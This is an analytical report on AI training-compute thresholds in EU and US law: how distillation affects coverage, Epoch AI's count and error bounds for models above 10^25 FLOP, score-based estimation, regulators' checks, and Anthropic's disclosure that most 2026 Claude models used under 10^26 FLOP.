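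For distillation and related techniques, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest either covering every student whose teacher is above the threshold or lowering the thresholds for reused models in proportion to the compute saved, up to about tenfold. A tenfold reduction would put the thresholds at 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States. The table applies both options to the example above and to three of R1's students, using Epoch AI's estimates for the original models.

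| Small model | Counted compute (FLOP) | Current thresholds | Teacher above threshold | Thresholds lowered tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 3.2 × 10^24 | Not covered | Covered in both | Covered in the EU |
| Llama 8B student of R1 | 7 × 10^23 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Qwen 32B student of R1 | 3.5 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered in the EU |
| Llama 70B student of R1 | 6.3 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered in the EU |

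The evidence for a tenfold saving is mixed. Pistillo and Villalobos cite one experiment in which distilled models matched other models with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving, and another in which the student used 50 times less compute than its teacher. Some of their other examples compare model size rather than training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos note that researchers didn't design most of these experiments to measure savings, and they call for better estimates.

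A rule that covers student models according to their teacher's compute would avoid the need to estimate how much compute the student saved, but regulators would have to define a student. If the definition included any model trained on web pages containing another model's answers, as V3 was, almost every new language model would count as a student of a larger one. The Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data partly because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. A developer that trains on a closed model's outputs may also be unable to find out how much compute the teacher used.

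Pistillo and Villalobos would also count unusually heavy computation when a model answers, because it can substitute for training compute. This rule would cover small reasoning models directly, but it would be difficult to apply to gpt-oss-120b because users choose the reasoning effort. The same downloaded model could be above or below a threshold depending on the setting. Pistillo and Villalobos expect the rule to be hard to enforce for mathematics and coding, where extra computation while answering can replace the most training compute and regulators would have to watch hundreds of much smaller models.

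## Epoch AI's count of large models and how far its estimates can err

Anyone can calculate the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 or gpt-oss-120b because their developers published the necessary figures. Most developers of closed models publish neither parameter counts nor chip-hours, so determining which of their models are above a threshold is partly guesswork. Epoch AI keeps a public list of 33 models that it estimates at 10^25 FLOP or more. It has found another 22 that it believes are below that level but can't confidently rule out. If its methods often err by a factor of two or three, some models that seem to be below the EU threshold may be above it, and vice versa.

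### The 33 models

The count dates from mid-2025, and Epoch AI was still publishing it unchanged in late November 2026. Its *Data Insights*, a running list of short analyses, had no newer figure by 3 December.

The true number must be much higher by now. The list lacks xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI elsewhere describes as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced roughly two models a month above 10^25 during 2024. At that rate, the total would have reached nearly 70 by December 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above the state threshold of 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80.

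To compile the list, Epoch AI reviewed every recent release from seven companies that it knew had enough hardware, and looked more briefly at other developers. It also searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to be above 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuned versions don't count separately, so V3 and R1 would be one entry. The list omits unannounced models.

Epoch AI grades each entry as high-precision, low-precision or speculative. The table groups the entries by the evidence behind them.

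| Main evidence | Models | Number | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and data, hardware and time, or a total from the developer | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth, Nemotron-4 340B, Pangu Ultra, GLM-4, Doubao-pro, Inflection-2, Grok-2, Grok-3 | 9 | High-precision |
| Benchmark scores | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GLM-4-Plus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 | 7 | Low-precision |
| Benchmark scores combined with hardware details | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large 2 | 2 | Low-precision |
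| Cost, reported hardware, reported size, or comparison with another model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large, GPT-4, Aramco Metabrain, Inflection-2.5 | 5 | Low-precision |
| Judgement based on related models, quality and the developer's resources | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1, o1, o3, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 | 10 | Speculative |

Even some of the high-precision entries are less certain than the label implies. Meta was still training Llama 4 Behemoth when Epoch AI listed it, and the two Grok figures are based partly on statements by Elon Musk.

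Some of the low-precision entries rest on very loose inferences. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI derives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, almost the entire gap between the EU and state thresholds. Inflection AI said that it had trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP using Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI raised the figure to 1.0 × 10^25 because Inflection-2.5 outperforms Inflection-2, which the company had reported training with that amount. But a newer model can beat an older one with less compute, so Inflection-2.5 may well not belong on the list.

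Eight of the ten speculative entries have no compute figure. Sora and the two Veo models generate video, for which there are no standard benchmarks. Epoch AI included them because they seemed better than Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly under 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI and Google have more compute than Meta. For Claude Opus 4, it estimated a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP based on an older, smaller Claude model. The central estimate, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, puts Opus 4 above the state threshold of 10^26, which only one other listed model, Grok-3, exceeds.

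Epoch AI's main database uses different grades, which *Estimation* defines as 90% intervals. A "confident" value should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. These grades don't correspond exactly to the list's labels. The list labels GPT-4 low-precision, but the database's documentation uses it as the example of a speculative estimate. This may be because the database grades each model by the least certain of its compute, parameter count and data size.

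Even the best of these grades allows an error of a factor of 3 in either direction, which is less precise than the 30% accuracy that the EU expects of providers. A model estimated at 5 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used anywhere from 1.7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the EU threshold of 10^25.

### From test scores to training compute

When a developer discloses too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using other models whose training compute is known. The curve is flat at the bottom, where models are mostly guessing, steep in the middle, and flat again near a perfect score. The point on the curve that matches the model's score gives an estimate of its compute, and Epoch AI takes the median of these estimates across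 benchmarks.

A simple version of the curve shows how this works. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that ten times as much compute raises the log-odds of a right answer on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro by 0.79. The log-odds of a score s are ln(s ÷ (1 − s)). Suppose that models trained with 10^25 FLOP score 50%, where the log-odds are zero. Then:

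estimated compute = 10^25 × 10^(log-odds ÷ 0.79)

A model scoring 60% has log-odds of 0.41, so its estimated compute is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. At 69% the estimate would be 10^26.

Small differences in score change the estimate much more near the top of the curve. Going from 50% to 52% raises the estimate by about a quarter, but going from 95% to 97% raises it almost fivefold. Old benchmarks on which every good model scores above 95% are therefore nearly useless for making these estimates.

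Taking the median limits how much any one benchmark can distort the estimate. If five benchmarks gave 0.8, 1.5, 2.0, 3.5 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate would be 2.0 × 10^25, and would stay the same if the highest result were ten times higher. This matters because the relationship between compute and performance varies widely between tasks, and for some it doesn't follow an S-shaped curve, as Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* shows.

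*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) independently supports the general S-shape of the relationship between compute and benchmark scores. It fitted curves to the highest GPQA Diamond scores that frontier models achieved at each level of known compute, and a plain S-shaped curve gave largely the same result as a more flexible one. But the highest scores come from the most efficient models, so estimating compute from this curve would give something close to the minimum needed for a score, whereas Epoch AI wants the likely amount.

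#### Why reasoning models are left out

Estimating training compute from benchmark scores fails for reasoning models, because they score higher by computing more when they answer. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that, above 10^24 FLOP, scores on GPQA Diamond rise by around 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute. R1 scored 12.4 points higher than V3 on that test. An analyst who applied this trend to V3's training compute would conclude that R1 had taken about 11 times as much, but the actual increase was at most 3%.

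OpenAI's models probably show the same thing at a larger scale. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less training compute because OpenAI focused on reinforcement learning on a smaller model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that reasoning techniques let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute.

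Epoch AI therefore relied on other evidence for o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, namely the models they were probably built on and how much compute their developers had. Almost every leading model now reasons before answering, so the 2025 version of the score-based method applies to hardly any of the closed models of 2026.

### The test on models of known compute

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew, refitting the curves without them, and comparing the new estimates with the true figures. It left out Llama 3.1 405B once on its own and once with the rest of the Llama 3 family.

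| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error | Side of the EU line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high | Right |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high | Right |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high | Wrong |
| Llama 3.1 405B, alone | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low | Right |
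| Llama 3 8B, with family | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low | Right |
| Llama 3 70B, with family | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high | Wrong |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with family | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high | Right |

The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Epoch AI therefore calls them "fairly speculative", though still useful.

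The method put two of the seven models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, above the EU threshold when both are below it. The other five were easier cases, since most are far from the threshold. The method misplaced two of the three models with true totals between 3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

#### Efficient models look bigger than they are

Five of the seven errors were overestimates, and the largest was for DeepSeek-V2, the predecessor of V3 and also a mixture-of-experts model. Overestimates are expected for efficient developers because the curve shows how much compute a typical developer needed for a given score. If a developer gets the same score with a quarter of the compute, the estimate is four times too high.

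Epoch AI tried to reduce this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. That helped with closed models from 2024, which were probably more efficient than Llama, but it can't help with models much more efficient than any used to fit the curve. V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on all six tests in DeepSeek's comparison, so a curve passing through Llama's scores would give an estimate for V3 above 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, at least 11 times its actual total.

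The bias also grows with time. If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate that Barnett cites, a curve fitted to 2024 models would overestimate the training compute of a typical 2026 model about ninefold. Epoch AI knew of this problem and did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others whose compute it had estimated from scores.

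Score-based estimates can be too low for inefficient models, and GPT-4.5 may be one of these. Its score-based estimate is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, below the state threshold of 10^26. In its essay on GPT-5, however, Epoch AI uses an illustrative cost of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pre-training and about $500 million for training Grok 4. If both companies paid the same price per operation, scaling Grok 4's compute by cost would put GPT-4.5 at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, above the threshold. These costs are too rough to show which estimate is closer, but the result can clearly depend on the kind of evidence used.

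### The odds of being on the wrong side

The test gives a rough idea of how often a score-based estimate will put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose the errors are log-normal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that overestimates and underestimates are equally common. For a bell curve centred on zero, the average size of an error is 0.8 times the standard deviation σ. If a factor of 2.2 is the typical error, then:

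σ = ln(2.2) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.99

The chance that a model with a given estimate is really above 10^25 FLOP is the share of the bell curve that lies beyond this many standard deviations:

z = ln(10^25 ÷ estimate) ÷ σ

For an estimate of 5 × 10^24, z is 0.69 ÷ 0.99 = 0.70, and 24% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

These odds are probably too high. The 2.2 is the ordinary average of the seven error factors in the table, and the largest errors pull it upwards. Calculating σ from the logarithms of the seven errors gives 0.83. This fits the reported range better, since it implies that 95% of errors are smaller than a factor of 5.1, while a σ of 0.99 implies a factor of 7. The estimates were also too high by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and correcting for that lowers the odds further.

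| Score-based estimate (FLOP) | Chance of being above 10^25, σ = 0.99 | σ = 0.83 | Corrected for overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10^24 | 13% | 9% | 3% |
| 5.0 × 10^24 | 24% | 20% | 9% |
| 8.4 × 10^24 | 43% | 42% | 25% |

The same calculation applies to models with estimates above the threshold. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both estimated at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, each have a 32% chance of being below 10^25 with the wider σ, and a 45% chance after the correction. Adding up the chances for the seven models that Epoch AI estimated from scores alone gives an expected one or two of the 33 that are actually below the threshold.

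None of these percentages is very reliable, because they are based on only seven results from six models, three of which belong to one family. All six models have published figures, while the method is meant for companies that keep theirs secret and may train differently. The calculation also ignores that developers train far more small models than large ones, so a model with an estimate near the threshold is more likely to be an overestimated small model than the formula implies.

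The first row happens to match V3's total, but the 13% doesn't apply to V3, because its total is a direct estimate that doesn't depend on scores.

### Missing inputs, unclear rules and uneven efficiency

Most of the uncertainty about closed models comes from undisclosed inputs and shrinks quickly when a developer publishes information. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked the short formula against a detailed count for Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed count 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They also report that estimates from hardware and from parameters typically agree, and differ by at most a factor of 2, even when analysts have to guess some inputs.

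Estimates based on hardware are the less reliable of the two. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%, so an outsider who knows the chip-hours exactly can still be wrong by a factor of up to 3. An unknown number format adds to the error. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single chip. Its developers didn't report the format they used, which alone could change the estimate fourfold.

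Even with better disclosure, it would be unclear what compute to count. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest component, which gives a total of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines require providers to include the compute behind any weights they merge, which gives 10^26. Erben and colleagues' principle would also exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data, although they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals point the other way. The guidelines count that compute when the data is private.

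Epoch AI's database includes any pre-trained parts in a model's total compute but records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, whereas the EU and California both count fine-tuning towards the total. This made little difference while developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. But in September 2025, Epoch AI quoted an estimate that developers were able to increase the compute for later training tenfold every four months. If that compute grows to equal pre-training compute, leaving it out will halve the total.

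Even if the rules were clear, a model's training compute would be only loosely related to its score. Mertens and colleagues measured this relationship using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They predicted each model's MMLU-Pro score from its training compute, release period and developer, then examined the variation these factors didn't explain. Compute explained only about a third of the differences in performance across all the models.

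Developers differed greatly in how efficiently they used compute. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from each operation as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Even within one company and period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th. On a hard mathematics test, the difference was 186-fold.

An efficiency spread like this causes error when someone infers a model's compute from its score. On a bell curve, a 41-fold gap between those percentiles corresponds to a σ of about 1.45, much larger than in Epoch AI's test. Epoch AI's error was probably smaller because it combined several benchmarks and used reference models of similar efficiency. At σ = 1.45, a model estimated at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would have a 22% chance of being above the EU threshold.

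Scores are a better guide to training compute for the very largest models. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute, and find that developers' special techniques matter mainly for smaller models. This makes scores less useful for enforcing a threshold, because small, efficient models are the ones whose scores suggest training compute above the threshold when the true figure is below it.

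### What a regulator can check

The Commission can request a provider's technical documentation instead of inferring compute from test scores. According to Erben and colleagues, this documentation must cover training compute, training time and energy consumption. Providers of open-source models below the EU threshold needn't keep it, so for most of the Chinese models the Commission would have to rely on its general power to request information.

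Erben and colleagues suggest requiring every provider to report two figures for training compute, one calculated from hardware and one from parameters and data. A mismatch of more than a factor of 10 would be evidence that something was wrong. Energy records allow a further check. At 40% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, or almost 10 gigawatt-hours at full power on Epoch AI's figures for servers and cooling. A company that reported 5 × 10^24 FLOP but used 20 gigawatt-hours would need to explain why it used about four times the expected energy.

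These checks catch large discrepancies well but are poor at settling close cases. The two direct methods can legitimately differ by a factor of 2, so a regulator can't treat a gap of that size as a sign of fraud. A provider could also invent a consistent set of records. Detecting that would require access to the hardware or to data from cloud companies, and Erben and colleagues note that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

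They would also use scores, but only to decide which models to investigate, namely those that perform unusually well for their reported compute. V3 would certainly have been such a case in December 2024. Its chip-hours, parameters and token count would then have shown that DeepSeek was efficient and had not under-reported its compute, which an outsider could not have determined from V3's scores alone.

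Knowing how many chips a company has doesn't help much either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. At 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform 10^25 operations in about four hours and 10^26 in under two days. Several speculative entries on the list of 33 rest partly on the developer's resources. This was reasonable evidence in 2023, because few companies could train a model of that size, but now it shows only that OpenAI or Google could have exceeded a threshold with any model it chose. For closed models, outsiders depend on developers' own statements, such as Anthropic's about its 2026 Claude models.

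### How many of the models below the threshold are really below it

Very little of the performance attributed to open-weight models below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is due to errors in estimating their training compute. Ten of the models discussed so far have direct estimates below the threshold, based on their developers' own figures: DeepSeek's V3 (with R1), V4-Flash, V4-Pro and V4.1-Flash, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and K2.5, GLM-5, and A.X K2. Only V4-Pro's estimate, 3% below the threshold, is so close that the model's actual compute could plausibly be above it.

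The next closest model is GLM-5, at up to 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP. It would exceed the 10^25 threshold only if the count left out another 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 30 times the upper estimate for the whole R1 programme. The other eight models are further away, and V3 is below the threshold by a factor of 3. These eight could exceed it only if their developers had published false figures, because mistakes in outsiders' methods wouldn't be enough to close the gap.

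The estimates for closed models are much less certain. No one outside OpenAI can put a number on the chance that Epoch AI is wrong to place o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini below 10^25 FLOP. If the estimates for the 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out all lay between 3.3 and 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, the uncorrected odds would put between three and nine of them above the threshold. Of the 33 entries listed above the threshold, nine have good direct evidence, and the other 24 depend on scores, costs, comparisons or judgement.

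## Claude models of 2026 trained below 10^26 FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute the company uses to train its models. He said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that many had taken considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) summarises the post. McCandlish is also Anthropic's chief architect, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), so he should know how much compute the models took. 财联社's newswire item *Anthropic：已就前沿模型发展节奏问题与OpenAI进行了交流* (2026) presents the statement as the company's own.

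### What McCandlish left out

McCandlish didn't name any models. "Most" refers to the number of releases, so many of those models could be small or mid-sized, but at least some of Anthropic's best models must also have been below 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, guessed which ones in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below the state threshold and Opus 5.0 possibly was, while Opus 5.5 and the Mythos and Fable models may well have been above it. If he is right about Opus 4.6, it may never have been a "frontier model" under California law, even though CAISI rated it well above DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

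McCandlish gave no totals either. The post doesn't show that any Claude model is below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since a model trained with 9 × 10^25 would also fit his statement. He expects that a threshold of 10^25 could bring more Claude models under regulation, which suggests that some of those below 10^26 used more than 10^25.

It is also unclear exactly what McCandlish counted. According to backslashN, he later confirmed that the figures include post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pre-training). He isn't known to have explained whether they include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which the EU guidelines count, or how he treats several models built on the same base. IT之家 describes the figure as the compute for training a model, while 机器之心 describes it as the compute for a single training run, and the two can differ.

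McCandlish's statement can't establish that a particular Claude model is outside a particular law, because SB 53 also counts the compute a developer uses for later changes to its own model. If a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses another 2 × 10^25 for each of two successive updates, every run is below 10^26, but the total after the second update is 1.1 × 10^26. This may well happen, since Nesov thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are both likely to continue pre-training existing models.

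### Outside estimates of the leading models

Four days before McCandlish's post, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading frontier models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). That is more than ten times what most of the year's Claude models used. Both men could be right if Sacks meant only the largest models.

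The table compares other estimates. Those for Claude Opus 4.x and the two models below it are Nesov's, and the rest are Epoch AI's.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| GPT-5 | Less than GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's shift towards reinforcement learning |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Above 10^25 | Related models and Google's resources |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, training time and company statements |
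| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Comparison with an older Claude model |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with an older Claude model |
| Claude Opus 4.x | 7 × 10^25, revised from 3 × 10^26 | Prices, then McCandlish's post |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 3 × 10^26 | Guess |
| Anthropic's next large model | 1.5 × 10^27 | Guess |

McCandlish's post doesn't contradict the estimate for Claude Opus 4, which came out in 2025. But if later and better Opus models took less than 10^26 FLOP, either Anthropic reduced its training compute or Epoch AI's central estimate for Opus 4 is too high. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, 5 × 10^25 FLOP, Opus 4 would also be well below 10^26.

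In March 2025, Anthropic told the researcher Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). In December 2026, most new Claude models were still trained with less than 10^26 FLOP.

Nesov's revision shows how far off a careful outsider can be. He had used Anthropic's prices and likely profit margins to infer the size of the Opus 4 models, and arrived at about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each:

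6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (120 × 6.5 × 10^11) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After McCandlish's post he lowered these to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (60 × 4.5 × 10^11) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The new figure is a quarter of the old one. Nesov chose the new values to fit the post, so the figure isn't independent support for McCandlish.

The largest Claude models may still have taken well over 10^26 FLOP to train. A commenter on the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai* guessed, from the memory capacity of Google's chips, that Mythos has about 800 billion active parameters. At 60 tokens per active parameter, its pre-training would have taken 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, close to Nesov's guess for Fable 5.0. Nesov's highest figure is for a model whose pre-training Anthropic has postponed until January 2027.

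Even less is known about OpenAI's and Google's latest models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025. There seems to be no published estimate of training compute for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship at the end of 2026, or for any of Google's models from that year.

### Why less compute was enough

McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capabilities to better algorithms, but he still considers compute an important foundation for AI research.

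Anthropic had enough chips for larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of more than a million H100s at the end of 2025, about half of them at one Amazon campus in Indiana. At 40% utilisation, that campus could perform 10^26 operations in about six days. But Anthropic also needs chips for experiments and for serving users, and smaller models are cheaper to run.

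#### Reinforcement learning

On 22 November, shortly before McCandlish's post, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pre-training losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Anthropic's chief science officer responded with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), on the same day as McCandlish's post. Because pre-training loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, it can help show how much of the gains come from pre-training and how much from reinforcement learning.

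The table shows four OpenAI models from Kaplan's comparison, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is a general capability index that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points lower than o3.

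This supports Epoch AI's view that reinforcement learning let OpenAI train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have about the same loss, but their index scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

#### Better pre-training

Pre-training has improved quickly too. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the evaluation group METR found that the loss of 13 OpenAI models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Based on the losses alone, larger training runs could explain the acceleration as easily as better algorithms could.

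Better methods are the more likely explanation for the Claude models that stayed below 10^26 FLOP. But according to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss also fell sharply with an unreleased model from November. McCandlish's statement covers only released models, so the November model could have used far more compute.

#### Learning from a larger Claude

Distillation may also account for some of the savings. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5. If so, some of the compute behind Opus 4.8 was used to train Mythos 5. The EU guidelines do not count that compute toward Opus 4.8's total, and SB 53 probably does not either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, "was not trained in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model", as quoted by Epoch AI. No similar statement is known for the 2026 models.

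### How soon 10^25 FLOP could match today's 10^26

If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year, as in the estimate that Barnett cites, it falls tenfold in:

log(10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 2.1 years

Matching a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would therefore take 10^25 FLOP in early 2029. A developer with 10,000 H100s could then do it in a little over three weeks instead of almost eight months.

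The threefold rate is an assumption, and it predates the acceleration that METR found. The table shows how much the answer depends on it.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | Moonshot's claimed gain from Kimi K2 to K3 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | The estimate Barnett cites |
| 7-fold | 1.2 years | DeepSeek's V4 Pro and V4.1-Flash |
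| 60-fold | 7 months | An estimate on LessWrong |

The sevenfold rate comes from assuming that V4.1-Flash equals V4 Pro, which was released five months earlier and used 2.3 times as much compute. Five months is a short period for calculating a yearly rate, and the comparison relies on DeepSeek's own tests.

The highest rate is the least reliable. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* groups models by capability and measures how quickly the compute needed at each level fell. One critic argued that the result depended mainly on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3. The author recalculated without Grok-3 and still found a fall of 3.5 orders of magnitude (about 3,000-fold) a year in the group Grok-3 had affected most. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 FLOP one year would take 3 × 10^22 the next, which is hard to believe. The author concedes that the results span a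 very wide interval and depend heavily on choices that shouldn't matter much.

Without that estimate, the range is a little over one year to two and a half years. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027. If the compute needed fell threefold in the first year and tenfold a year after that, it would drop from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about a year and a half.

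People who want international limits on AI worry about the same arithmetic, since most proposals depend on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN gives the example of Plan A, under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances, which was supposed to be safe because inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the plan assumed, smaller unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner.

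Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that methods found in 2026 have cut the compute needed to train an equally capable model to about a third of what it was when Anthropic pre-trained Fable 5.0. On his figures, matching Fable 5.0 would still take 10^26 FLOP, and matching the newer Fable 5.2 would take more.

### Whether smaller training runs benefit equally

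The 2.1-year calculation assumes that improvements found in large training runs work just as well in smaller ones. Developers keep the methods behind the 2026 frontier models secret, and no published experiment is known to have tested this assumption with those methods.

A simple example shows why it matters. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one at 10^22 FLOP, but its advantage grows with scale:

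equivalent old compute = 10^22 × (new compute ÷ 10^22)^1.2

A developer would then need 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP to match what the old method achieved with 10^26, a 4.6-fold saving, but 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP to match what it achieved with 10^24, a saving of only 2.2-fold. Applying the gain measured at the frontier to small developers would therefore overstate their progress. Epoch AI has noted that some inventions help more in large runs than in small ones.

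Efficiency also varies widely at small scales. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, compares three families of older models on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a short text. DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, scored as well as the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models from 2023 with roughly a tenth of the compute. None of the three families used distillation, and all were trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Nothing in the Gopher paper obviously explains the difference, so other developers couldn't simply have copied the advantage.

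More recent evidence is mixed. V4.1-Flash was trained with less than half the compute of the EU threshold, which shows that at least some of the gains of 2026 are possible at that scale. But the same comment attributes part of the efficiency of models such as Qwen and R1 to distillation or data labelling. A small developer that can't obtain a stronger model's outputs may therefore need more compute than the general trend suggests. Anthropic can always use the outputs of its own models.

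### What each side stands to gain

McCandlish acknowledged that disclosing the figures helped competitors, but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy. Pachocki gave a similar reason for publishing OpenAI's losses. McCandlish's disclosure probably helped rivals only modestly. They learned that they could build a frontier model with less than 10^26 FLOP, and that better methods are therefore worth looking for, but he didn't reveal any model's size, training data or design.

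The post also helps Anthropic by advertising its efficiency and supporting its June proposal to set the compute threshold for large developers at 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish argued that this threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers because he believes it trains more efficiently, though he can't see other developers' figures. This is plausible if other large companies' main models are already above 10^26 FLOP, since the lower threshold would newly cover few of their models but several of Anthropic's.

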